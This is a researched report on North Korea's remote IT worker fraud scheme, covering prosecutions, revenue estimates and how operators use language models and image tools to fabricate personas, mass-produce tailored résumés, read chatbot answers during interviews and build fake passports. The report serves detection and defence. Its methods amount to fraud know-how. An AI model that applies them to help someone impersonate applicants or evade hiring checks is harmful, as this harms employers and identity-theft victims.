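# Detecting AI-assisted identity fraud in remote hiring: what employers and AI providers can observe

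## What is the North Korean IT worker scheme, and who takes part in it?

The North Korean IT worker scheme is a state programme that places technical workers in remote jobs abroad under false or borrowed identities and takes most of their pay. The workers write software, build websites and maintain databases for companies that believe they have hired an American, a Ukrainian or a Singaporean. Most of them live in China or North Korea, with smaller groups in Russia, Laos and a few African countries, according to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the eleven-government Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The workers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to prepare applications and get through interviews. In July 2026 the US State Department, the FBI and ten allied countries jointly warned about the scheme, according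 to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

### Why North Korea sends workers into foreign jobs

The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 over its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The sanctions block much of the trade through which the country would normally earn foreign money, and it has long made up part of the loss by sending workers abroad. It sent restaurant staff and construction workers to China and Russia and kept most of their wages. Flare and IBM X-Force's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026) treats the IT workers as a continuation of that practice at much higher pay. According to the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), an IT worker overseas earns at least ten times as much as a North Korean in a foreign factory or on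 a building site, and in some cases more than $300,000 a year.

In 2017 the UN Security Council tried to end North Korea's export of workers. Resolution 2375 bars member states from giving North Koreans work permits unless a UN committee approves. Resolution 2397 required members to send home, by December 2019, North Koreans earning income on their territory, with limited exceptions. Other resolutions require members to freeze the assets of listed North Korean bodies, and nearly all the IT teams that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team identified answer to bodies on that list. Working remotely under a false name avoids these rules because the worker needs no permit from the employer's country, and an employer who doesn't know the worker is North Korean has no reason to report them or block their pay.

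The pay matters to the weapons programmes because largely the same organisations send the workers and build the weapons. The U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI wrote in 2022 that most of the overseas IT workforce belongs to the 313 General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which controls the development and production of nuclear weapons and missiles. Other teams work for the atomic energy ministry and the army. Some of the money goes into domestic construction and consumer goods instead, and no public source gives the proportions.

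The state's share is easier to estimate. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) puts it at 85–90% of the workers' income. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes the deductions in more detail. A worker typically owes half of all income to the parent organisation, at least another 5–10% to the government, and further cuts to superiors and partners. The worker may keep as little as 5–10%. Each team's manager must ensure that every worker meets a monthly quota of at least $10,000. That quota is high if workers typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month, the range that 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) takes from the same investigation. Some workers end up paying out of their own pockets. State security officers watch some overseas teams to deter defection, and the American agencies consider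 it likely that some workers are subject to forced labour.

### One placement, from persona to payment

In June 2025 someone applied to Nisos, an American company that investigates this kind of fraud, for a remote job as an AI architect. Nisos played along, and its account, *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*, follows the placement through most of its stages.

Workers apply under a persona, an identity with its own name, documents, career history and online accounts. The persona in this case was a software architect in Florida with more than ten years of experience. Nisos (2026) found that the personal details belonged to a real Florida resident. The email address was new, and the phone number was an internet line, which can be registered from anywhere. Other workers invent a person, or pay the owner of a genuine account on a freelance site to let them use it.

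The résumé repeated the job advertisement almost word for word. In the video interviews, the candidate seemed to be reading AI-generated answers from the screen. When the interviewers asked how "Hurricane George", which they dated to 1998, had affected the candidate's Florida home, the candidate said the property had suffered only minor rain and wind.

Nisos then offered to send a work laptop. The candidate gave a delivery address that differed from the one on the résumé and had no link to the real Floridian. The address was a laptop farm, a home or office where someone keeps employers' laptops switched on and online so that workers abroad can control them. Nisos had set up the laptop to send back data, and its camera showed what looked like a closet full of devices. About twenty of the forty or so devices on the network belonged to the farm. Small hardware units attached to the laptops sent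 out the screen image and accepted keystrokes over the internet, so a person on another continent could use each laptop while the employer saw a connection from a house in the right country.

Nisos was setting a trap and had no real job to fill, so the evidence for the remaining stages comes from other investigations. Once hired, the operator or a substitute does the assigned work through the laptop. The salary goes to a bank or payment account in the persona's name, or to a third party who takes a fee and forwards the rest. Some workers ask for cryptocurrency instead. The money then moves quickly to people with no visible connection to the job, often in China, which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team calls North Korea's main banking and laundering hub. For example, in late 2023 a North Korean bank official in Shenyang handled nearly $4 million in payments on Chinese bank cards for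 fellow nationals, at least one of them an IT worker.

Freelance contracts can involve fewer steps, with no company laptop or payroll, but freelance sites demand identity and bank details and suspend accounts that fail their checks. Flare and IBM X-Force found that teams still take on large volumes of freelance work but increasingly want full-time jobs, which are steadier and pay better. Screening for full-time jobs is stricter, and the teams often need help from people in the West to pass it.

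### Who does what

More than one person is usually involved in the scheme. The core operator is the North Korean worker who controls the persona, and these workers belong to organised teams. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes a cell in which an administrator and a manager oversaw team leads, who directed 22 operatives with one to four personas each.

Some teams have a fluent English speaker attend the job interview in place of the person who will do the work. Hayden McKenzie, an independent researcher, obtained invitations to two online workspaces that a North Korean cell used. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the cell's "callers", who spoke good English, attended interviews and client meetings while developers did the technical work. One new caller had no technical skills and had never been through an interview, but within days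 of her arrival the team had booked her to meet a client's chief executive.

A facilitator is a person outside the core team who lends an identity, hosts a laptop, attends an interview or moves money for it. The cell that Nisos studied called these people "natives", while Flare and IBM X-Force call them collaborators and use "facilitator" for staff inside the organisation. Earlier FBI guidance listed their services as hosting and reshipping laptops, opening financial accounts, setting up front companies and helping to pay for AI models. By October 2026 an FBI notice had added taking urine tests and being fingerprinted in the worker's place. The notice also describes a move towards more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that one raid does less damage. Raids in Texas in September 2026 fit this pattern. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that officers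 seized 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 homes, or fewer than five per home. Some facilitators know whom they are helping, while others have answered an advertisement for easy money. The workers deliberately look for Americans in financial trouble.

Subcontracted freelancers do some or all of the work, usually for a fraction of the salary. The U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI described these freelancers in 2022, and the FBI now reports that whole jobs are passed to people in Pakistan, India, Nigeria and neighbouring countries. Many do not know who employs them. In recorded recruitment interviews that Flare and IBM X-Force examined, candidates were confused when the recruiter suggested a more American name. The person doing the work may therefore be neither the applicant nor a North Korean, so evidence that a worker is a programmer in Lahore does not rule out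 the scheme.

The last person involved is the one whose identity the team has stolen. The cell that McKenzie observed kept a spreadsheet with the identification numbers, bank details and credit scores of three real American women. Victims may first learn of the theft from the tax authorities, and the FBI advises anyone who receives a tax form for a job they never held to contact the business and the FBI. Employers who circulate lists of suspect names can harm victims again, because those lists may include the victims' real names.

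### What the scheme is not

A North Korean hacking campaign known as Contagious Interview also involves remote jobs and false identities, but it targets job seekers. Hackers pose as an employer, invite a software developer to an online interview and ask the developer to install a program for review. The program steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and lets the hackers control the computer remotely. The American security firm Palo Alto Networks identified the campaign in November 2023 and gave the fake applicants a separate name, Wagemole. Either group could be behind a fake job advertisement, since the IT workers also post them to find people who will sit interviews or host laptops.

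North Korea's IT workers and hackers do overlap. 38 North criticises the eleven-government report for treating IT workers as an extension of the state's hacking units, and points to a 2024 theft from the online game Munchables. The thieves, probably IT workers, took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million, then struggled to move it and gave it back. They could write the code but knew little about laundering. The criticism seems fair about motive, because most teams want to keep earning the salary and a theft ends it. Such workers still put employers at risk. According to the FBI, they almost always take company data out, because most are under orders to record their screens as proof of a day's work.

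An ordinary applicant who cheats with AI applies under a real name but lies about ability, perhaps by reading a chatbot's answers aloud, then turns up for the job and keeps the wages. Someone who secretly holds several jobs also uses a real name but hides each job from the other employers. Both may be breaking a contract or a company rule, but unlike the North Korean workers, neither is pretending to be another person or sending the pay to a sanctioned government.

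North Korean IT workers and other remote workers can look identical to an employer, since people in both groups read AI answers in interviews and hold several jobs at once. An employer who catches a candidate reading from a screen learns something about the candidate's honesty but almost nothing about their nationality. The FBI acknowledges "significant signature overlaps with legitimate remote employment" and adds that hired third parties can completely hide North Korea's involvement from the victim.

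### Who might notice

No single organisation sees a whole placement. The employer meets the candidate, checks the documents and manages the laptop, while a hiring platform (a job board, freelance marketplace or professional network) can compare thousands of accounts. The FBI's July 2026 *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* therefore has separate lists of what platforms and employers should look for. The platform list includes several accounts opened with one identity document, which an employer with a single applicant could not find. The employer list includes a face on video that does not match the photo ID.

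Payment firms can see a salary arrive and immediately move to an unrelated person's account abroad. A model provider, the company that gives people access to a language model, receives the requests that users type. When the cell that McKenzie watched wrote a persona's biography in ChatGPT, the drafting passed through the systems of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, while an employer would see only the finished biography. Governments can piece such evidence together through searches, seizures and intelligence, though often after the worker has been paid for months. The scheme targets a varied group of employers. Research by Okta, a company that sells login software, found that only about half of the targets were technology businesses and about 27% were outside the United States, The Record reported.

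Any of these parties can observe two kinds of evidence, signals and indicators. A signal is a fact that makes fraud more or less likely, such as a request to send the laptop to an unexpected address. It may have an innocent explanation, such as a recent move. An indicator is an identifier that investigators have tied to a known operation, such as an email address, a payment wallet, or an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Official notices often use "indicator" for both. A match with an indicator is usually stronger evidence than a signal, but indicators are useful only while the team keeps using them, and IT workers change accounts and addresses unusually fast.

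A false positive is an honest applicant or user whom a detection method flags as fraudulent. The FBI warns that aggressive controls against IT workers carry an unusually high risk of false positives, which harm legitimate employees and qualified applicants. The size of the problem depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all applicants or users who are fraudulent. When fraud is rarer, honest people make up a larger share of those the same test flags.

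## What do court records and investigations show about its scale and harm?

American prosecutions provide the most detailed public account of the scheme. Court records give names, dates and sums of money for particular placements, and several defendants have pleaded guilty. Most of those convicted are facilitators in the United States, because the workers are usually abroad and beyond the reach of American law enforcement.

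### The Chapman case

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, and the scheme also defrauded two foreign businesses. The employers included a major television network, a carmaker, an aerospace manufacturer, a luxury retailer and a Silicon Valley technology company. The workers deliberately targeted some of these companies, and kept a collection of job advertisements from companies they wanted to join.

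The companies sent their laptops to Chapman's house, where she stored them with notes showing the employer and identity for each. Fortune (2025) reported that she installed remote-access software and filled in identity forms for the workers. She also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched the house in October 2023.

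Some wages went straight into Chapman's bank accounts. Others came as payroll cheques, which she forged in the names of the people whose identities the workers were using. She then sent the money overseas. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and Chapman charged the workers $176,850 for her help, about 1% of the total.

The workers used 68 stolen American identities, each at four or five employers on average. Revenue averaged about $55,000 per business, which is low for the six-figure jobs described in The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm*, so many of the placements probably lasted less than a year.

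Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The judge also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 meant for the North Koreans and to pay a judgment equal to her fees.

### Other prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced a sweep across 16 states in which officers seized about 200 computers, 29 financial accounts and 21 fraudulent websites. According to Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025), FBI agents searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms and arrested Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey.

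Kejia Wang managed the American side of the operation. Zhenxing Wang was one of at least five facilitators he supervised, who together kept hundreds of employers' computers in their homes. The two men also set up shell companies to make the workers look like employees of legitimate American firms, and employers paid millions of dollars into those companies' accounts. In 2023 Kejia Wang travelled twice to China to discuss the scheme with people there, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. Kejia Wang was sentenced to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026). Eight other defendants were still at large.

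Two smaller cases each ended in an 18-month sentence in May 2026. Erick Ntekereze Prince of New York used his company, Taggcar, to supply American businesses with "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false identities. Matthew Knoot of Nashville received laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the group had stolen, and installed software that let a North Korean in China use them. After the FBI searched his home in August 2023, Knoot destroyed evidence and made false statements. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026) counts these as the seventh and eighth sentencings of American laptop farmers in five months.

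In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges in Ohio against 14 people. Police had arrested two Americans, Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo. Ten others are based in China, and the names of the last two are sealed. No court has yet tested these allegations. Officials announced the charges together with the September raids in Texas, but the department did not answer when Greig asked whether the charges and raids were connected. Much of the indictment concerns another American, Trey Michael Nolte, who allegedly ran a shell company for the scheme and recruited Bostelle. Prosecutors did not charge Nolte and have not explained why.

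News reports in August 2026 gave a total of 39 people arrested or charged. The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces* attributes the number to an FBI official interviewed in a *Wall Street Journal* documentary. It is not a published Justice Department count, and it is unclear who is included. In the article's English version, the official says "our team" arrested or indicted 39 Americans, but then describes the group as including North Korean IT workers. "Our team" could mean one FBI unit or the whole bureau. The figure is best read as a rough official tally from before the Ohio charges.

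The sums in the main cases are as follows.

| Case | Announced by | Employers | Revenue | Employers' other costs | Facilitators' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | IRS, July 2025 | 311 | More than $17 million | Not stated | $176,850 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Justice Department, April 2026 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | At least $3 million | Nearly $700,000 among six people |
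| Prince and co-defendants | Justice Department, May 2026 | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | More than $1 million | $89,000 for Prince |
| Knoot | Justice Department, May 2026 | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | More than $500,000 | $15,100 |
| Bostelle, Pena Carrillo and others (charged) | Justice Department, October 2026 | More than 70 | About $3 million | Not stated | Not stated |

The "other costs" were mostly for checking and repairing computers and networks after the fraud was discovered. Knoot's victims spent about twice as much on this as they had paid in wages, so an employer could lose heavily even if the software it received was usable.

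### Why the revenue estimates differ

The five cases add up to about $26 million over several years. Officials estimate that the whole scheme brings in far more, hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea until 2024 estimated that the country's IT workers earned $250–600 million a year. It attributed that sum to about 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 at home, according to Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*. That is an average of $62,500 to $150,000 per worker per year, or roughly $5,200 to $12,500 a month. This range is plausible for teams whose managers demand at least $10,000 a month from every worker.

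The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which took up similar work outside the UN, estimated that North Korean IT workers brought in $350–800 million in 2024. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses the same range. This estimate is harder to reconcile with the number of workers, because the team counted only 1,000 to 2,000 overseas, according to the Asia Business Daily. If 2,000 people each earned $10,000 a month, the top of the range the team considers typical, they would bring in $240 million a year. Workers inside North Korea and unusually high earners would have to bring in at least another $110 million to reach the bottom of the estimate. They may well do so, but the published figures do not show how.

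The US Treasury's estimate is the highest. *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, from March 2026, put the revenue at "nearly $800 million in 2024" and gave no method. The United States belongs to the monitoring team, and the figure almost matches the top of the team's range for the same year, so the Treasury probably quoted the upper end of a shared estimate. If so, its figure does not independently confirm the team's. The UN and monitoring team ranges overlap between $350 million and $600 million, and the difference between $250 million and $800 million is not evidence that the scheme tripled in size.

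All these figures describe gross income, not the smaller sum that reaches the weapons programmes.

### Counting the companies

The American security firm CrowdStrike reported in August 2025 that North Korean IT workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the previous twelve months, 220% more than in the year before, when the total would have been about 100.

CrowdStrike, which calls this group of workers Famous Chollima, looks for them on its customers' networks and, according to the Justice Department, helped the FBI with the Texas operation. A security vendor can count only what its own tools and investigators find or what its customers report, so its total omits companies that use a rival product or never discover the fraud. The count can also rise because the vendor has gained customers or become better at recognising the workers. More placements probably contributed to an increase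 as large as 220%, but the figure does not measure how fast the scheme grew.

Prosecutors, by contrast, count the employers in one conspiracy, often over several years. The count of 309 American companies in Chapman's case is close to CrowdStrike's 320 by coincidence, and adding the two would make little sense because some companies could appear in both.

Both counts are far too low to account for the revenue estimates. At the Chapman case's average of $55,000 per business, 320 companies would have paid about $18 million. At that average, $350 million a year would require more than 6,000 companies. Freelance contracts, which may not appear in counts of infiltrated companies, could make up part of the difference. Otherwise, either most of the employers remain unidentified or the revenue estimates are too high.

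### Theft, extortion and threats

Some workers draw a salary and also steal from their employers. In the Wang case, someone overseas used a company laptop between January and April 2024 to copy files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included technical data marked as subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology. The Justice Department did not say whether the data reached North Korea's government.

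Other workers have played a part in cryptocurrency thefts. Besides the Munchables theft, 38 North points to an attack on Onyx DAO, a cryptocurrency project, and a breach at the exchange BtcTurk. Private companies supplied the evidence linking these thefts to IT workers, so the links are less firmly established than the facts in a guilty plea.

Workers who extort an employer have usually already copied its data. The security firm Secureworks investigated a contractor who took proprietary data almost immediately after starting work in mid-2024 and later threatened to publish it unless the former employer paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns* also describes a case at KnowBe4, a security training company, which hired a worker who used a valid but stolen American identity and then tried to misuse the company's systems. By January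 2025, extortion was common enough for the FBI (2025) to issue a notice about it.

Dismissing a suspected worker carries a risk, because the worker no longer has a salary to lose but may still hold the company's files. Even if the worker returns the laptop, the employer can't be sure that they kept no copies.

In October 2026 the FBI said that workers who had been found out were now threatening physical violence to demand payment, Greig reported. The workers have sent American facilitators to intimidate victim companies and the people who host laptops. Facilitators have also made in-person threats against companies that removed the workers' accounts. The FBI did not say how many incidents it knew of, so these reports do not show how common such threats are.

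### Harm to people whose identities are stolen

The 68 people in the Chapman case and the more than 80 in the Wang case had no part in the jobs done under their names. Employers reported much of the income in the Chapman case to the tax and social security authorities as if the victims had earned it, so a victim's records may show several extra salaries.

Victims can face more than a tax bill. One man in Georgia said that after his personal information was stolen, he could not open a bank account, borrow money or rent a home, according to The Asia Business Daily. The trade in identities can also be large. Polish authorities arrested and extradited Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who the Justice Department said took part in a scheme that stole the identities of hundreds of people. A court has since sentenced him.

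A person whose identity is stolen cannot replace a date of birth or work history the way an employer can replace laptops and passwords. That person may have to persuade each bank and agency separately that the records are wrong.

### Attempts to reach the US government

The Chapman record supports the claim that the scheme tried to place workers at two US federal agencies, but not that it succeeded. The IRS announcement of Chapman's sentence describes the attempts as "generally unsuccessful", which leaves some doubt about whether any worker briefly got in. The public radio station WYSU (2025) identified the agencies as Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings. Some statements go further than this evidence. A senior official said in the same announcement that Chapman had exploited companies and government agencies, and NBC News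 wrote in 2026 that her operation had infiltrated more than 300 American organisations, "including government agencies".

Identity fraud can also reach federal agencies through their contractors. In May 2024, the Justice Department announced a case against Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland, who later pleaded guilty. Vong had let a man in China use his credentials to do remote software jobs, including one on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration.

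The FBI expects more attempts of this kind. It said in October 2026 that North Korean workers were looking for identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a security clearance, and were asking active-duty military personnel to host laptops. A court has already convicted at least one US Army member for letting North Koreans use his identity.

### The spread to other countries and occupations

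Most of the public court cases are American, which makes the scheme seem more concentrated in the United States than it is. Five of the eleven governments behind the July 2026 alert are European, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Dutch police arrested one of Prince's co-defendants, a Mexican national, in January 2025, the Justice Department reported.

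North Korean workers have also applied to European employers. The *Wall Street Journal* followed one small North Korean team for more than a year and found that in just over three months it had applied to more than 1,000 companies in the United States and Britain. The team received at least nine job offers, and nine salaries would be a good return for a small team. A researcher quoted by TechTarget thought the workers were drawn to Europe partly because people there knew less about the scheme. None of this gives a reliable count of workers placed in European jobs.

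The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes workers using the same false identities and laptop farms to get remote jobs outside technology. In the Ohio indictment, by contrast, the employers included healthcare, retail and manufacturing companies, but the jobs were still in IT. A hospital that screens its programmers carefully could miss a fraudulent applicant for a remote administrative job, and a programming test would not help an employer check applicants for sales jobs.

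### Undetected placements and the use of AI

Prosecutors find some kinds of placement more easily than others. Agents can search a house full of company laptops and charge an American resident, but they can do neither when a freelancer works from China on their own computer. Companies may also dismiss a worker quietly, or never realise anything was wrong. One FBI agent in the *Wall Street Journal* documentary argued that thousands of Americans must be involved, because even the largest laptop farm yet found held only about 100 machines. The agent was extrapolating from the presumed size of the scheme, not counting, but the estimate suggests that prosecutions may cover only a small part of it.

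Court records contain even less information about AI. The conduct in the Ohio case allegedly began in 2019, and Prince's part in his scheme began in June 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so such schemes could evidently place workers without modern chatbots. Prosecutors announcing the cases in the table described stolen identities, remote-access software and shell companies, but did not say how many applications or interviews involved AI. The team that the *Wall Street Journal* followed used AI at most stages of applying, but this doesn't show how many other teams do the same or how many of its nine offers it would have won without AI.

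## How do language models help a false applicant get hired?

The best evidence on how the workers use AI comes from companies whose services they used and from investigators who got inside their teams. The workers use language models such as ChatGPT to write résumés, cover letters and answers for someone to read aloud, and other tools to alter photographs, voices and live video. They use language models at every stage of hiring, while image and voice tools matter mainly when the applicant has to show a face or speak. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* reports that the workers' operations have grown in scale and sophistication with AI since 2024.

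### Inventing a career

A persona's employers, dates and university must match across the résumé, the online profile and the application form, and whoever attends the interview has to know them. A language model can draft all three in minutes, so the worker doesn't have to write them in a foreign language.

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes dozens of accounts that the company banned, whose users seemed to be preparing for every step of recruitment. They used the models to write résumés, profiles and cover letters for fictitious applicants, often for a specific job advertisement. They also invented people to give the applicants references and recommend them for jobs, and wrote social media posts to recruit real people who would host laptops or lend their identities for background checks. During interviews, the users apparently asked the models for answers to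 technical and behavioural questions. Once hired, they used the models for the job itself and for excuses, such as reasons to avoid video calls.

OpenAI could not determine these people's locations or nationalities. It connected them to North Korea because they behaved like workers Microsoft and Google had described, so the case is weaker evidence about North Korea than a guilty plea or a seized laptop. OpenAI also saw only a small part of the operation, and said that judging its impact would require information from other organisations.

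McKenzie saw similar work from inside a North Korean cell. The cell generated employment histories with a fixed prompt, and one of its rules was "No U.S. companies", which makes a career harder for an American employer to check. The cell used several ChatGPT conversations to give the persona of its new caller, Jasmine, a university, a home address and a five-minute introduction timed for the interview. A shared workbook held about 1,200 female identities for eight countries. The cell had generated birthdays hundreds of rows ahead of the names.

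Teams evidently disagree about what makes a work history convincing. The users OpenAI banned in February often gave their personas American addresses and jobs at prominent companies. Prominent companies impress recruiters, but an American employer can check the jobs with a phone call.

Some workers simply ask AI services for lists of names from a particular culture and email address formats to match (Microsoft, 2026). One of Microsoft's sample prompts is a request for 100 Greek names, which a novelist might also make. Other teams prepare more carefully. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes at least 22 personas, some supported by specially configured ChatGPT assistants. Standing instructions could keep an assistant's answers consistent with one career, although Recorded Future's summary does not explain how the workers set theirs up.

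A language model can't supply a valid social security number, so many teams buy or steal a real person's identity and use AI to invent the work history. The cell that Nisos studied paid brokers $20 to $200 for each item of identity information. It then checked that the numbers were valid and usually opened new email and LinkedIn accounts in the real person's name. Its workers used their personas to vouch for one another's past employment. They also built a website for a fictitious former employer, but Nisos found no sign that they had used it.

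Even with AI, a false applicant's résumés don't always match. The man who applied to Nisos in June 2025 had at least three résumés online under the same name. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) found that they listed two universities and many different employers. Someone had probably written them at different times for different jobs. Each may have looked plausible to an employer who saw only that one.

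### Fitting the résumé to the job

Many employers use software to filter applications before a person reads them. This filtering favours applicants whose résumés list the skills in the advertisement, and language models are good at rewriting a résumé to include those skills. Microsoft observed workers asking AI tools to extract the required skills from job postings, then adjusting their personas to match.

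Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams*, published in April 2025, describes how some workers also use services that test a résumé against screening software, revise it and test it again. Ordinary jobseekers buy these services too, and one service promised to help applicants "outsmart employers' robots".

More surprisingly, people working for the scheme also used recruitment platforms designed for employers. Okta suggests that they could advertise a job at a front company to collect honest applicants' résumés and cover letters as models, and could also see which applications the platform's software ranked highly. Okta had identified the accounts with help from US authorities and other trusted parties, and observed which services they were used to access. It could not see what anyone did beyond the login page, so it inferred how the workers used the services from what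 those services offer.

Tailoring a résumé closely to a job advertisement can produce claims that no real applicant would make. *Hiring an Insider Threat…On Purpose* reports that the résumé sent to Nisos, which copied much of the advertisement, claimed more years of experience with some tools than the tools had existed. An automatic filter that checks only whether a skill is listed would miss this, but a specialist who knows when the tools came out would notice it.

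### Applying in bulk

OpenAI's second case study titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) reports that by June 2025 some users were trying to automate the writing, whereas the users of the earlier accounts had created their personas by hand. It divides the newer users into core operators, who ran the campaigns, and people who were probably contractors.

The core operators combined job descriptions, skill templates and persona profiles to generate résumés automatically. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which contains the June case, adds that scripts ran in loops to produce consistent work histories, education and references. The operators also looked for help building tools to track their applications. They wrote advertisements for contractors in several parts of the world and drafted text to recruit Americans who would receive company laptops. They researched how to control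 those laptops remotely and how to feed outside video into a meeting.

The probable contractors used ChatGPT to complete application tasks. They also wrote what looked like messages asking the core operators about payment and their assigned personas. There was some evidence that people in Africa were posing as applicants. Across the two groups, OpenAI saw users ask for help with application questions, coding assignments and live interview questions, with answers based on résumés they had uploaded.

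OpenAI again said it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, or independently judge whether the campaigns had succeeded. It described the automation as an attempt, so the case shows what the operators wanted to build but not how well it worked.

Besides the writing, someone has to complete each employer's form, answer recruiters and keep track of which persona has applied where. Okta found people in the scheme using AI services that fill in forms and track candidates through the hiring process. Others gathered the phone, email and chat accounts of many personas on one screen, with tools to translate and summarise the messages. A few people could then arrange interviews for dozens of candidates.

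The clearest figures on the results of bulk applications come from the cell that Nisos infiltrated. Between December 2024 and September 2025, its 22 workers submitted at least 166,893 applications, took part in 21,645 interviews and received 76 job offers, according to Nisos (2026). About 13% of applications led to an interview, and roughly one interview in 285 led to an offer. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives 0.35% as the share of applications that led to an offer, but that is the share of interviews that did. The share of applications was below 0.05%, or about one in 2,200.

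The interview count works out to more than three a day for each worker, counting weekends, so it may include short screening calls and several rounds with the same employer. Even so, the cell was much better at getting interviews than at passing them. It could tolerate so many failures because each application took little effort and the jobs paid about $55,000 to $230,000 a year.

Other teams send fewer applications and win offers at a higher rate. The small team that the *Wall Street Journal* followed won roughly one offer for every 110 companies it applied to. The gap is about twentyfold, though the comparison is rough because a team can apply to the same company many times. Sending more applications with AI does not seem to be the only way to win jobs, or the most efficient one.

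People still do some of the bulk work. In October 2026 the FBI said that North Korean teams were paying South Asian and West African freelancers to apply by hand to as many jobs as possible. Filling in forms should be one of the easiest stages to automate. The teams may use freelancers because they are cheap, or because they can get past the checks that websites use to block automated accounts.

None of these investigators compared similar teams with and without AI, but one North Korean team's financial records show that the spread of chatbots did not guarantee higher earnings. GitLab, which runs a site where programmers store and share code, found the records of the team, which was probably based in Beijing. The team earned the most in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the least in the third quarter of 2025. GitLab suggests that greater public awareness of the scheme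 may explain the decline. The team earned its money mainly from freelance work, so its results may have little bearing on applications for full-time jobs.

### Rehearsing and answering questions

An interview is harder to fake than a résumé because the applicant has little time to prepare each answer. False applicants use AI to practise beforehand and to get help during the call.

Okta observed workers using services in which an AI agent conducts a practice interview, records it and suggests improvements. Some of these services claim to advise on lighting, video filters and conversational manner. Okta thinks workers could use the sessions to check whether a scripted answer or an altered face would be convincing. The services can also help a nervous candidate prepare, and Okta could not see which purpose the workers used them for. Workers in the cell that Nisos studied also practised their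 accents with specialised apps.

During live interviews, the same workers placed a ChatGPT window over the video call. Nisos describes answers appearing as transparent text on the screen, so the worker could read them while seeming to look at the interviewer. This lets a worker answer a technical question without knowing the subject, though they still have to understand the question, wait for the text and say it naturally.

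The applicant at Nisos did this badly. He began several answers with "How can I say?" while looking at another screen. Nisos noticed that he used the phrase for questions he couldn't have prepared for, and took it as a sign that he was waiting for a chatbot. Many people who speak English as a second language use such phrases to gain time, so the phrase alone would prove little. Nisos wrote that when the interviewers later asked him to show earlier work on his screen, he reported connection problems and ended the call.

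A coding assignment that the applicant completes alone is easier to fake than a live coding test, because nobody watches the work and a model can write the program and explain it. In a live test, the applicant must work in front of the interviewer, but an assistant can still help. Nisos reports that in some interviews, an American employed by the cell appeared on camera while a North Korean worker supplied the technical answers through a remote connection to the computer. To the interviewer, answers from a hidden colleague could look much the same as those from a chatbot.

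As of February 2025, OpenAI had not seen the suspected workers use its speech-to-speech tools, which listen to a person and reply aloud. The users wanted text that a human could read out. This observation is nearly two years old and covers only one company's accounts, but it fits what Nisos saw in its interviews and in the cell.

### Changing a face or voice

Tools that alter images have at least three uses in the scheme: making a profile photo, putting a worker's face on an identity document, and changing how someone looks during a video call. The evidence for the first two is much stronger because the altered files often survive.

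The most detailed example is a North Korean software team that created at least 135 synthetic identities. GitLab found the team's projects on its site and published its analysis in February 2026. Biometric Update credited the analysis to GitHub, which is a different company.

The team collected photographs from social media, AI image generators and other sources, then swapped faces between them to make new headshots. An illicit document service put the headshots on fake passports with invented details. The team had not paid for the passports, so they carried watermarks, which the team removed automatically. Other programs opened email and professional networking accounts, made connections and contacted possible clients. Most of the personas claimed to live in Serbia, and others in countries such as Poland and the Philippines.

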